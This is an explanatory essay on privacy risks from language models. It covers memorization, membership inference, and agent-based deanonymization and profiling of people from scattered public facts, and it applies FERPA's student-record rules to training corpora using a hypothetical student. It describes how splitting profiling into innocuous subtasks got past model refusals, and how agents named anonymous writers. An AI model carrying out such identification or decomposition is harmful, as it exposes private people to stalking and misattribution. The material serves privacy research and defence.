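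OpenAI researchers have since found a similar dependence in a more controlled setting. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and attached an invented four-digit code to some of the senders. They measured memorization by ranking the true code among all 10,000 possibilities. Codes that appeared only twice ranked well above chance when the training data also contained other codes repeated up to 64 times. When every code appeared only twice, the signal vanished, even though the tested records were the same. The total number of emails with codes also differed between the two runs, so the experiment does not isolate which property of the other records was responsible.

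Their work also shows that repetition alone is not enough for memorization. When the email to be rewritten already contained the code, the model learned to copy it and often could not recall it later, even after many repetitions. A few repetitions could be enough when the code was missing from the email and the model had to supply it. A directory page that lists a hometown after each name is closer to the second case, because the model cannot copy the hometown from earlier on the page. This comparison is only suggestive, since the experiments covered fine-tuning and not initial training on web text.

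A model may retain information that it no longer outputs. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's email, and then on unrelated text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. Further fine-tuning raised recall by 6 to 21 percentage points, although the researchers supplied no real addresses for it. Recall rose even when the fine-tuning data left out all the people being tested. In one comparison, recall rose from 42 to 63 percent in a model that had been trained on the addresses but did not rise in a matching model that had not, so the gain depended on the original exposure.

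This revival was much weaker when the link between a person and the secret was arbitrary, and also after a procedure designed to make the model unlearn the data. Email addresses may be unusually easy to bring back because they often follow from names. Even so, a developer's tests before release cover only the model as it is then, and anyone who fine-tunes it later may get a different result.

### Detecting whether a record was in the corpus

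Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. It usually relies on the probabilities the model assigns to the record's words, because training on a record tends to raise them. Researchers often summarize accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random one from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

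For years nobody could say how well membership inference worked on large models, because many benchmarks compared older training documents with newer outside ones. A program could separate the two by their dates and topics without using the model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many comparison models of up to a billion parameters instead of relying on weaker shortcuts. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

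Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B with the same data in the same order, except for some substituted documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to include in the training data. They used the publicly released model for comparison because it was nearly identical but had not seen the substitutes.

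Comparing the model with its twin gave an AUC of 0.767 for documents that the model saw once. But when the test was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of outside documents, it caught only 3.8 percent of the documents the model had seen. If 100 of 10,000 documents were in the corpus, the test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag 99, so a flag on Dana's roster would almost certainly be a mistake. Outsiders do not have an exact twin, and attacks with no comparison model did little better than chance.

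Detection is much easier when a model has seen a document repeatedly or when evidence from several documents is pooled. The test caught most papers once the model had seen them between four and eight times. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model had trained on the collection. A college might be able to show that a developer had used its athletics website, but not that the corpus included Dana's page.

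Their experiment also shows why a high probability can be misleading evidence that a model trained on a particular text. Scientific papers that they never inserted became about 4 percent more probable per token, because the model had trained on other papers of the same kind. Inserting a paper added only about another 2 percent. Similarly, a model might assign a high probability to Dana's biography because it trained on the biographies of Dana's teammates.

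Smaller, specialized training sets are riskier, and the mere fact that a record is in one can be private. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied models that flag conversations in which a user seems to be in trouble. Their attack could identify 19 percent of the training conversations labeled as showing distress, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Someone who already had a copy of a conversation would learn that it was in a set of distressed users' conversations, much as someone who sees a student's name on a list of financial aid recipients learns that the student receives aid. Filtering by content did not protect the conversations, because the exposed ones had no obvious features in common, but adding noise to the model's outputs helped.

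### What deleting text can achieve

Developers commonly respond to memorization by removing duplicates, a sensible defense against verbatim recall because recall rises sharply with repetition. Removing every copy of a sensitive passage is better still, because Carlini and colleagues found some memorization even of text with very few copies.

Near-copies are much harder to remove. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already discarded almost half of the original data as duplicate documents. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each. For a sample of sequences with about 1,000 exact copies, the researchers estimated that each had another 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. Some developers also delete any run of 50 tokens that occurs twice, but about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits would remain. Deleting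 shorter repeated runs would remove more near-copies but also cut useful sentences from unrelated documents. These figures come from heavily repeated text, such as Wikipedia articles on French villages that follow one template, so they are weak evidence of how many near-copies a typical student's biography has.

Deleting training data is least effective at preventing a model from combining facts. Software that searches for personal details can remove Social Security numbers, but it is not designed to remove a race result or the distance between two towns. The training text in the hidden-city experiment contained no sensitive string for such software to find. A developer could block a particular inference by deleting enough of the facts behind it, but would first have to identify which inference posed a risk and which facts supported it. Each deletion can also change what the model retains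 about other people.

Research has concentrated on the part of the problem that deletion handles best. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade and found that 92 percent dealt with memorized training data or with cryptographic protection for conversations. Under 8 percent dealt with everything else, including inferring personal attributes and gathering scattered public facts about one person.

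## How language models identify people from harmless details

A language model can expose a person even if it has retained nothing about them. Someone can give it a set of anonymous posts, or let it search the web, and ask what the material reveals. The model may infer an attribute of the writer, such as a home city, or identify the writer by name. Inferring that an anonymous rower comes from Fairbanks does not identify the rower, because many other people come from Fairbanks too.

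### Inferring a home city or an income

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first comprehensive test of how well pretrained language models infer personal attributes from text. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labeling them by hand for age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then had nine models predict the same attributes from the comments. In one illustration, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the commenter in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver.

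GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5 percent of the labels, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2 percent. It did best on sex (97.8 percent), worst on income (62.5 percent), and got 86.2 percent on location. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost 1/100 as much as human labelers and took 1/240 as long. Unlike the models, the labelers could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases.

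These scores measure agreement with careful human readers, because nobody checked the labels with the Reddit users. The comments also came from forums where people tend to reveal these details. A description that combines several inferences is less reliable than any one of them. If GPT-4's errors were independent, it would get sex, location and age all right for about 66 percent of people, and a search based on all three would start from a wrong description for the rest.

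Memorization explains very little of the result. Staab and colleagues found that the models had memorized only a few common web addresses and quotations from the comments. GPT-4 could infer where the writer lived from general knowledge of hook turns, so deleting that person's comments from its training data would not have prevented the inference.

### From a description to a name

By 2026, researchers had automated the process of finding a person's name from their attributes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent, a model that can use tools such as web search, then tried to identify the user.

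The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, wrongly named 25, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Its recall, the share of people it correctly named, was 67 percent, and its precision, the share of its names that were right, was 90 percent. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was 25 to 52 percent and precision was 72 to 90 percent.

The agent could search the whole web, so this test had no fixed pool of candidates. To measure the effect of pool size, Lermen and colleagues reversed the task. They started with the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and looked for those people's Hacker News accounts among about 89,000 active ones. Their system shortlisted accounts with similar content, and a reasoning model picked the best match or declined to choose. At 99 percent precision, the system found 45.1 percent of the 987 people's accounts, while an older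 statistical method adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings found 0.1 percent. When the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, the new system's recall at 90 percent precision fell only from 68 to 55 percent.

Another of their tests is closer to the mosaic effect because it used only opinions about films. They split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and more specialized ones, then tried to match each user's two sets of comments. The system matched far more users when it could combine comments about several films. At 90 percent precision, it matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

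All these people were probably easier to identify than a typical anonymous writer. As the researchers acknowledge, someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page may not have been trying to hide. Two interview studies in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) suggest how much this matters. In the first, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on the web pages of real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit. The five best models, given web search, correctly named 47 to 48 percent of these people. In the second, they examined 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had released without names, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent.

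The figure for the real interviews is low partly because nobody outside Anthropic knows who the participants were, so a correct name may be impossible to verify. Everyone in the artificial interviews was also guaranteed to have a public page containing the same facts, so neither percentage is a good estimate of the risk to an ordinary student. Scientists are easier to identify because they describe projects they have also published. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists in the Anthropic set and judged that their agent had named nine correctly and two incorrectly.

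*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless tasks without being asked, though they did so more often on request. When the researchers repeated the Netflix attack with very little information about each viewer, agents identified 79.2 percent of viewers, compared with 56.0 percent for the older method.

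### Profiling someone whose name is known

Often the searcher already has the person's name. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a person's name and employer or university and gathers whatever else it can find. A stranger with a school directory could do the same. This differs from identification because the system starts with a known person instead of picking one from a pool of candidates.

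They tested it on 30 consenting researchers, each the first author of a computer science paper, and checked every fact by hand. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system collected about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes for less than $3. Of these facts, 93 percent were correct, which left about seven false statements in each profile. With GPT-4.1, each profile contained about 21 false statements. Human experts took 18 minutes and found about 15 facts, all correct. Nobody knows what share of the public facts about each person the system found, because no complete list exists.

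Researchers have unusually full public records, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. The system found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed that 92 percent were correct. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, it worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home, and the volunteer's approximate wealth. No single post contained any of this. The harm is similar to that of a stranger learning when and where a person regularly walks.

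Chen and colleagues also read public reactions to a case in which AI search tools had compiled scattered data about students. The students' names and schools were often public already, and the commenters objected to the compilation. In a separate survey, 60 people rated conclusions drawn from many sources as more invasive than facts found in one, but they disagreed about whether looking up public information invades privacy at all. That disagreement is a problem for any rule based on what people generally consider harmful.

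### Counting the people who still fit

Someone deciding whether to release a document needs to know how easily its subject could be identified, but a success rate only describes past attacks. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for producing a shortlist of people who could still be the document's subject.

The auditor chooses an attack, a pool of candidates and the background information the attacker has. The attack ranks the candidates for a set of test documents whose subjects the auditor knows. The auditor uses these results to calculate how long a shortlist must be to include the right person 95 percent of the time, then applies the same cutoff to new documents. If the new documents resemble the test set, their shortlists will include the right person at least 95 percent of the time on average. This guarantee applies to documents as a group,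 so Dana can't use it to conclude that a particular document is safe.

Huang and colleagues showed that risk depends strongly on background information. They tried to match court records to 1,268 candidate cases, first with the records as released and then with indirect identifiers hidden.

| What the attacker knows about each case | First guess correct, as released | Median shortlist | First guess correct, clues hidden | Median shortlist |
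|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic details only | 5.2% | 1,268 | 0.3% | 1,268 |
| Keywords | 97.3% | 1 | 87.2% | 4 |
| Text of the case | 99.4% | 1 | 96.4% | 1 |

One attacker could easily trace a record that was almost untraceable for another. Matching was easy in this test because the keywords came from the cases themselves. In a harder test with 1,000 short biographies, the first guess was right 36 percent of the time and the median shortlist had 264 names. When one language model first extracted clues from the text, the first guess was right 42 percent of the time and the median shortlist fell to 189 names, but a second model made almost no difference.

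A shortlist is valid only for the attack the auditor tested. Using blog posts, Huang and colleagues calibrated the method for an attacker who had ten posts by each author, then tested it with an attacker who had only one. The shortlists included the right author 83.5 percent of the time, short of the promised 95 percent. New models and search tools keep changing what attackers can do, so an auditor would have to repeat the audit regularly, even after releasing the document.

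The table below compares the main results. A dash means no cost per person is available for that test. In the audit, the attack always produces a name, so precision and recall are the same.

| Test | Candidate pool | Precision | Recall | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues: forum users, web search | Open web | 90% | 67% | $1 to $4 |
| Lermen and colleagues: finding a known person's account | 89,000 | 99% | 45% | — |
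| Lermen and colleagues: film comments | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% | — |
| Chen and colleagues: profiles of researchers | None, name given | 93% of facts | Unknown | Under $3 |
| Huang and colleagues: biographies, no language model | 1,000 | 36% | 36% | — |

### Confident wrong names

Each wrong identification in these experiments named a real person. If an agent attributes an anonymous post about drug use to the wrong student, a coach or employer may question that student about something someone else wrote. At 90 percent precision, an agent makes one wrong identification for every nine correct ones.

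Attackers can reduce errors by keeping only the names a model is sure of. For the six strongest setups that Wen and Li tested with web search, this raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent. But confidence ratings don't mean the same thing from one model to the next, so a user can't judge how reliable a single answer is from its rating alone. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence "high", it was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for "very high". Without web search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right in only 55 percent of the cases it rated "very high", down from 99 percent with search.

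Precision also falls when most of the people being searched for are not in the pool, just as most of a membership test's flags are wrong when few of the tested documents were in the corpus. If only 1 percent of the people are in the pool, and an attack correctly names 45 percent of them but wrongly names someone for 1 percent of the rest, more than two-thirds of the names it gives will be wrong. The experiments with fixed pools mostly avoided this problem by including a match for everyone.

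Using Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack could still identify about 9 percent of the matchable users at 90 percent precision with a stricter confidence threshold. That estimate seems fragile because it came from about 5,000 users without a match, and 90 percent precision requires that practically none of them receive a name. If the attack wrongly named just one in 10,000 such users, a rate too low for the sample to detect reliably, it would produce about 11 wrong names for every correct one.

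### Rewriting text and other defenses

Removing names and places is the standard defense, but it leaves most of the risk. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymizer that deleted every location it detected, and GPT-4 still inferred the right location about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent. The tool helped less when the clue was subtle, such as regional slang, than when writers had stated a fact outright. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that models had identified. At least one model still identified 85.3 percent of them.

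Adding false details protects privacy better than leaving blanks, but not reliably. When Wen and Li replaced identifying attributes with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy fell by half. Several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested a more thorough rewriting method on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that agents had already traced to a person or a small group. Their system, AURA, uses a web-searching model to find details that could identify the speaker. It then rewrites those passages in vaguer wording, generates several versions and picks the one that best hides the speaker. If versions tie, it picks the one that loses the least content. Three different models then tried to identify the speakers again.

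| Treatment of the 53 interviews | Still identified, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Standard removal of names and similar details | 26 to 40 |
| Earlier anonymizer based on a language model | 10 to 12 |
| AURA | 0 to 7 |

AURA's versions kept 72 to 76 percent of the information that a researcher might want from the interviews. In the best result, none of 53 interviews was identified, but the true rate for similar interviews could still be as high as about 5 or 6 percent. A later model might also find clues that these three missed, and nobody can take back a transcript after publishing it.

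Rewriting protects text that is meant to be anonymous, but it can't do much for a roster or an honor roll, whose purpose is to name people. Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers use initials in award announcements where possible, avoid linking a person's profiles together, and remove hidden data, such as locations, from photographs. They also helped volunteers ask for particular pages to be removed, and some publishers took down both the originals and the copies.

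Developers can also instruct a model not to identify people, with mixed results. In Wen and Li's test, such instructions reduced accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, the largest drop of any defense they tried. But of the responses that withheld the name, 37 percent came after the model had already retrieved it during its search, and 58 percent still described the person's distinguishing details. Chen and colleagues found that similar instructions stopped almost nothing. Their system divides profiling into small tasks, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, and the only refusals came from GPT-4o, on 6.9 percent of its reasoning tasks. Hidden instructions that people could put on their own web pages to confuse a profiler also failed.

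The difference probably comes from how the researchers posed the task. Wen and Li asked openly for a name, which a model can recognize as a privacy risk. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block attacks made up of ordinary tasks, such as summarizing a page or comparing two biographies. They suggest that platforms limit bulk access to user data and that providers monitor for misuse. These measures would make large-scale attacks harder but would not stop someone looking for one person.

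### The dispute over memorization

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorization and too little to risks like these. In their count of privacy papers, 48.4 percent dealt with leaks of training data, 5.8 percent with inferring attributes, and only 0.2 percent (two or three papers) with gathering scattered facts about a person. They call verbatim recall of pre-training data an overrated threat, especially for text that appears fewer than four times, but accept that fine-tuning on small sets of private data is a real risk.

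The count is limited evidence of neglect because it starts in 2016, and agents that can search the web and compile a profile have existed for only a small part of that time. Work on training data also began earlier because researchers can define and measure it more easily. The experiments support the argument better. The models that Chen and colleagues tested drew their profiles from the live web. Without web search, they got almost none of the facts about the 30 researchers right, although some models refused most of the requests.

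Other results show that training data still matters. Three of Wen and Li's models identified 15 to 28 percent of the interviews without any search, so they must have used what they had learned in training. Wen and Li's subjects had answered questions on a popular forum and may have been better known than Chen's researchers. Large models can also memorize a sentence after one exposure, so the claim about rarely repeated text looks too strong. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li and colleagues could recover forgotten email addresses only from a model that had originally trained on them.

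A developer could reply that the training corpus deserves the attention because the developer controls it, while other people own the web pages an agent reads and users decide what to paste into a prompt. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's instructions or monitoring. Two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were open-weight. Once such a model is public, its developer can no longer change what it learned or cut off its access to a search engine.

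Besides controlling the training data, the developer of a hosted model can restrict its search tool, train it to refuse to identify people, and watch for accounts that look up one stranger after another. These measures are imperfect, but they address the risk when someone combines the facts.

Even careful control of the corpus gives limited protection. Removing Dana's roster entry can prevent a model from recalling it, but any agent can still find the page online. In Wen and Li's tests, models identified the right person more than 88 percent of the time once a search result contained that person. The model also keeps its general knowledge about rowing, Fairbanks and college timetables, which is enough for many inferences about a text someone gives it.

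## Applying the student-record rules to a training corpus

A developer can check whether records that look harmless separately become sensitive when a model learns from them together, although no developer can prevent every inference a model might draw about Dana. FERPA's rules suggest four questions for that check. Neither the Department of Education nor any AI researcher appears to have proposed them as a test for training data. The Department wrote its rules for people who release files, so each question must be paired with something an auditor can measure in a model.

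### Four questions and how to measure them

| Question | Origin in FERPA | What an auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Joining.* Does combining sources attach a new sensitive fact to a named person? | The linking rule | How much more often the model states the fact than a comparison model trained without the person's records |
| *Presence.* Does a record's presence in the corpus reveal something? | The 2007 letter on lists of financial aid recipients | How often membership inference correctly flags a record, at a low rate of false flags |
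| *Confirmation.* Can the model confirm a private detail that a user supplies? | The confirmation rule | How highly the model ranks the true detail among plausible false ones |
| *Accumulation.* Does the risk change when earlier releases and public sources count? | Paragraph (f) and section 99.31(b)(1) | How many people still fit the description, with and without outside sources |

Testing whether a model joins facts from separate documents to reveal something sensitive about a person requires a list of sensitive facts. A school's non-directory information is such a list by default, but a developer would have to write one, perhaps starting with grades, discipline, health and financial aid. The auditor then asks the model about named people and asks the same questions of a comparison model that never trained on their records. A consistent difference between the two models' answers comes from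 the records. Both models should write out their reasoning, since models join facts more reliably that way.

Whether a person's record is in a dataset matters when someone chose the records by a criterion, such as having applied for aid. A general web crawl has no such criterion, so finding Dana's page in it shows only that the page was online.

For the confirmation question, the auditor gives the model one true detail and several false ones of the same kind, in random order. The model fails if it picks the true detail more often than the comparison model does. The auditor should count refusals separately for true and false details, because a refusal can also confirm a detail.

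Answering the accumulation question gives the number of people a document could be about, and FERPA sets no minimum for that number. Huang and colleagues suggest that a publisher choose a minimum and withhold or edit any document with fewer possible subjects. They cite guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner that uses a re-identification risk of 0.09, or about one chance in eleven, as a threshold.

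### Five pages about one student

Suppose that a corpus contains five pages relevant to Dana, whose university has 20,000 students:

- The university's directory gives each student's name, major, email address and dormitory.
- The rowing roster shows 60 names with photographs, majors and home towns, and the same page gives the practice times.
- The spring honors list names every student with a grade average of at least 3.7.
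- A Fairbanks newspaper reports that Dana is rowing again after missing the fall season.
- On a forum for the university's students, an anonymous writer mentions studying chemistry, rowing for the university, and making the honors list after a fall at home getting treatment for depression.

Only one of these five pages, the forum post, mentions depression, and it names nobody. The other four name Dana. A filter that examined one page at a time might pass all five. The table shows how someone could start with the post and use the other pages to find its writer.

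| Page added | What it contributes | Students who still fit | Question that raises a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | The writer attends the university | 20,000 | None |
| Directory | 400 students major in chemistry | 400 | None |
| Roster | Six of the 400 row | 6 | Accumulation |
| Honors list | Three of the six made the list | 3 | Accumulation |
| News item | Only Dana missed the fall | 1 | Accumulation and joining |

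A guess has one chance in 400 of being right after the directory and one in six after the roster, so the Ontario threshold would already flag the collection then. The joining question applies clearly only at the last step, when the depression is linked to Dana's name. With three candidates left, a reader would strongly suspect each of them, but that probably would not amount to "reasonable certainty" under FERPA.

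The count also shows which deletions would help. Deleting the directory would change nothing, because the roster also lists majors. Deleting the news item would still leave three students who fit the forum post. Deleting the forum post would remove the sensitive fact, so a developer who has time to remove only one page should choose the post, even though it is the only page without a name.

These numbers are invented, and they depend on complete lists and a truthful writer. Suppose another chemistry student on the team had opted out of the directory and the roster, and had also missed the fall. The pages would point to Dana even if the other student wrote the post. That mistake would be serious because it would attribute an illness to a student who may never have had it. Huang and colleagues measure how often the right person is missing from the pool of candidates, because their guarantee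 weakens as this happens more often.

A shortlist of one shows what a reader with all five pages could work out, but not that a model has done so. To test the model, the auditor would ask it why Dana missed the fall and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the forum post. Suppose the first model answers "depression" in 10 percent of attempts and the second in 9 percent. Most of those answers are then guesses based on why students in general take leave. They could still hurt Dana, but deleting the post would hardly reduce them.

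A coach who already suspects the reason for Dana's absence can ask whether it was depression, a knee operation or a death in the family, and the model only has to rank the right answer first. A model could therefore pass the joining test and still fail the confirmation test. The presence question flags none of the five pages. The honors list shows that Dana's average was at least 3.7, but the university disclosed that by publishing the list.

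### The argument for the test

The case for relying on these questions has four premises:

1. FERPA's rules identify the risk that comes from combining facts.
2. Language models combine facts in much the same way as the readers FERPA is concerned with.
3. A developer can apply the rules to a training corpus.
4. A corpus that passes poses little risk.

### Risks that FERPA's rules leave out

The best evidence that FERPA identifies the risk of combining data is the U.S. Department of Education's example of three tables that together expose one girl. Matching was also the Department's main concern in its 2026 letter on student voting, where it wrote that FERPA concerns are "at their zenith" when a study joins directory and non-directory information. However, the linking rule applies only to facts that FERPA already protected.

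The strongest objection is that all four questions can miss the risk in a bundle made entirely of directory fields. A stranger could use Dana's photograph, dormitory and practice times to wait for her outside the boathouse. Yet the bundle attaches no protected fact to Dana, its presence reveals nothing, and the stranger has no private detail to confirm. Counting the people who match the details doesn't help either, because the pages already name Dana.

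*FERPA Directory Information as Anchor Data* (Dissent, 2016) raised this gap years ago. It quotes the blogger Bill Fitzgerald, who observed that people would consider a breach of all the listed fields substantial, yet schools can share the same fields without a parent's consent for as long as a child is enrolled. Dissent wanted Congress or the Department to require that families opt in before schools share this information. That would expose fewer students, but those who opted in would be just as easy to find as before.

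A defender of the test could add a fifth question, whether someone could use the combined facts to find, contact or impersonate the person. An auditor could measure this by giving an agent the pages and asking where the student will be at a certain hour. FERPA offers some support for the question, since the Department considered what a person could do with student ID numbers when it decided whether schools could publish them. But nearly every athletics website would then fail the test, as would the ordinary campus directory that Congress meant to allow. Without the fifth question, the premise holds for sensitive facts joined to names and for the re-identification of anonymous records, but not for stalking.

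### How a model differs from a reader with several files

A reader of a school's tables sees exact values and combines them. A model retains repeated text best, so it is likely to retain Dana's roster facts but not the forum post, which appears only once. Even if it retained both, it might fail to combine them without writing out the steps.

Supporters can answer that people now use models with search tools and long written reasoning, so an agent that finds the post and the roster doesn't need to have memorized either. That danger is real, but it comes from material on the web rather than in the training corpus.

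The developer should run the test twice, once without search to measure what training contributed and once with search to measure what the product can do. If the model fails only with search, the developer should look at the search tool and its monitoring, because cleaning the corpus would have little effect.

FERPA's idea of disclosure is also hard to apply to training. A registrar who works out from three files that Dana had depression has disclosed nothing until they tell someone outside the school. On a strict analogy, training is like the registrar's private reasoning, and only the model's answers are like disclosure. A company that runs a model on its own servers could then defend itself by filtering the answers. For an open-weight model, the closest equivalent to disclosure is publishing the weights, since anyone who downloads them can keep trying to extract the information they retain.

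The analogy does not cover inferences from general knowledge. If a user pastes the forum post into a prompt and asks where the writer grew up, the comparison model would answer just as well, so under the joining question the answer would not show a problem with the training data.

### What a school knows and a developer does not

A registrar has a list of students and a file with labeled columns, and knows roughly what people at the school can find out. Someone screening a web corpus has none of these. The text mixes facts about millions of people, many of whom share names, and no column separates a major from a diagnosis. Software can look for majors and diagnoses, but it would need to recognize that "a fall at home" might refer to medical leave.

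The lack of a school community is a bigger problem than the lack of columns, because the number of people who fit a description depends on what the reader already knows. A teammate who remembers which chemistry student was away in the fall would recognize Dana from the forum post. Someone with only the post and the directory would have 400 candidates, and a stranger with all five pages would have one. FERPA's standard is what an average person at the school could work out, but there is no comparable average reader of the web.

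If the auditor assumes the most capable reader, almost all web text about individuals fails the test. Paragraph (f) covers facts that are "linkable" to one person, and a search agent can often link a job, a town and a hobby to a name. Restaurant reviews, wedding announcements and hobby forums would all fail along with Dana's pages, so the test wouldn't help a developer decide what to remove.

The auditor could instead measure only the risk that training adds to what is already public, but then almost every public page would pass. An agent can already find all five of Dana's pages online, so a model that has memorized them adds little risk. FERPA is closer to the stricter approach, because publicity about a student makes a redacted record harder to release. That approach is harder for a developer, who would have to exclude most of the web from training, than for a school, which can withhold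 a single file.

An auditor can partly make up for the lack of a community by replacing the imagined average person with a specified attacker, as Huang and colleagues do, and stating what the attacker knows, what tools they have and how many attempts they get. Two auditors who disagree about the right attacker can then still agree on the result for each one. Choosing the attacker still takes judgment, and a developer who wants to pass will be tempted to choose a weak one.

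The developer also does not have to find every person in the corpus. An auditor could recruit volunteers who know the true answers, or insert pages about invented people. Even if 300 randomly chosen people produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In a corpus that described 100 million people, that would be a million people. Volunteers may also differ from people who would never agree to take part, and the researchers decide how often invented people appear.

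A developer can apply the questions to a sample of the corpus, assuming a specified attacker. This is a real audit, but it is much less than FERPA requires of a school, which must make a reasonable determination about the records it releases.

### What a pass would predict

Nobody has shown that collections that pass these questions leak less than those that fail. A passing result can also become outdated, because new attacks or later fine-tuning can expose details that the audited version did not reveal.

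Researchers could test the premise by building a hundred small training sets about invented students, with different amounts of overlap between the pages, and scoring each set on the four questions. A separate team that had not seen the scores would then try to extract or infer the students' secrets from the trained models. If the sets that passed leaked almost as often as those that failed, the questions would be useless for predicting leaks. The experiment would be fairly cheap with small models, though the result might not apply to large ones.

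For now, a developer can learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. A model that consistently ranks Dana's true diagnosis first is leaking information, regardless of one's view of FERPA. A pass shows only that one set of attacks did not work on one version of the model. In the mathematical game built from FERPA, a pass is more informative than a failure. A developer could use the game where the loss of capability is acceptable, and the four questions elsewhere.

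### A small set of school records and a web crawl

The test works much better on a small collection from a known source. Suppose Dana's university fine-tunes a model for an advising assistant on notes about the 500 students who were on academic probation last year.

| Issue | Notes on 500 students | Web crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Staff can list the sensitive facts in each note | Nobody has a full list of the people or the facts |
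| Presence | Reveals that a student was on probation | Usually reveals only that a page was online |
| Confirmation | The university knows the true answers | The auditor needs volunteers or invented people |
| Accumulation | The pool is 20,000 students | The pool could be anyone |
| Comparison model | Cheap enough to train several | Extremely expensive at full scale |

The presence question raises no concern for Dana's public pages, but it raises the most serious one here. Someone might have an old email to an adviser from each of the 20,000 students and want to know which emails are in the probation set. At the rates Hughes and colleagues found for distressed conversations (19 percent caught and 5 percent wrongly flagged), an attack would flag 95 students who were on probation and 975 who were not. A flagged student would have about a 9 percent chance of having been on probation, up from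 2.5 percent for a random student. This is weak evidence against any one student, but a suspicious reader might not treat it that way.

The university also has remedies that a developer training on a web crawl lacks. It can group the notes by student, which makes user-level differential privacy possible, at least in principle. It can give access only to advisers who could already read the notes. It can also mix in notes about students who were never on probation, so that membership in the corpus no longer reveals that a student was. The developer has no register of people to group the text by and usually cannot control who reads the same pages elsewhere.

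Some collections fall between these two. A company might fine-tune a model on essays from hundreds of schools, with names removed. It knows where the essays came from but may not know who wrote them, and people in a student's town could recognize the author from one essay about a parent's arrest. The accumulation question is probably the most useful one for such a collection, if the auditor counts candidates within each school rather than across the country.

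### Where FERPA binds an AI developer

For the university's advising notes, FERPA applies directly and no analogy is needed. An outside company can receive education records as a "school official" if it meets four conditions that Cole sets out:

- The school determines that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the records.
- The company performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
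- The school has direct control over how the company keeps and uses the records.
- The company obeys FERPA's limits on use and redisclosure.

A contract can establish direct control, and Cole notes that a provider's standard terms of service are sometimes enough. So a school may have agreed to the terms that govern its students' data without negotiating any of them.

The company may use the records only for the job the school gave it. Fine-tuning an assistant for that school's advisers could be part of the job. Improving a general model that the company sells to everyone looks like a different purpose, and the Department's guidance generally rules out such reuse. This limit applies to training itself, before the model has answered anyone, so FERPA restricts vendors more than the comparison with a registrar's private reasoning suggests. If the model later gave Dana's grade to an outside user,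 the company would also seem to have redisclosed a record.

Direct control is harder to reconcile with training. A school can tell a company to return or delete a file, but deleting the file would not remove whatever the model had learned from it. The Department does not appear to have explained whether a contract can give a school direct control over what a model has learned.

A company can avoid these limits by removing all PII, but it must then meet the standard in section 99.31(b)(1), which requires a reasonable determination that students can't be identified through single or multiple releases, taking into account other reasonably available information. A vendor that shares supposedly anonymous student data therefore already faces a legal test close to the question of whether accumulated data can identify someone.

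FERPA does not stop a developer from training on the five public pages. The newspaper story and the forum post did not come from an education record, and the directory exception puts no limits on anyone who copies the other three. Opting out might not have protected Dana either, because the newspaper would still have named a rower who missed the fall and the forum post would still have described such a rower.

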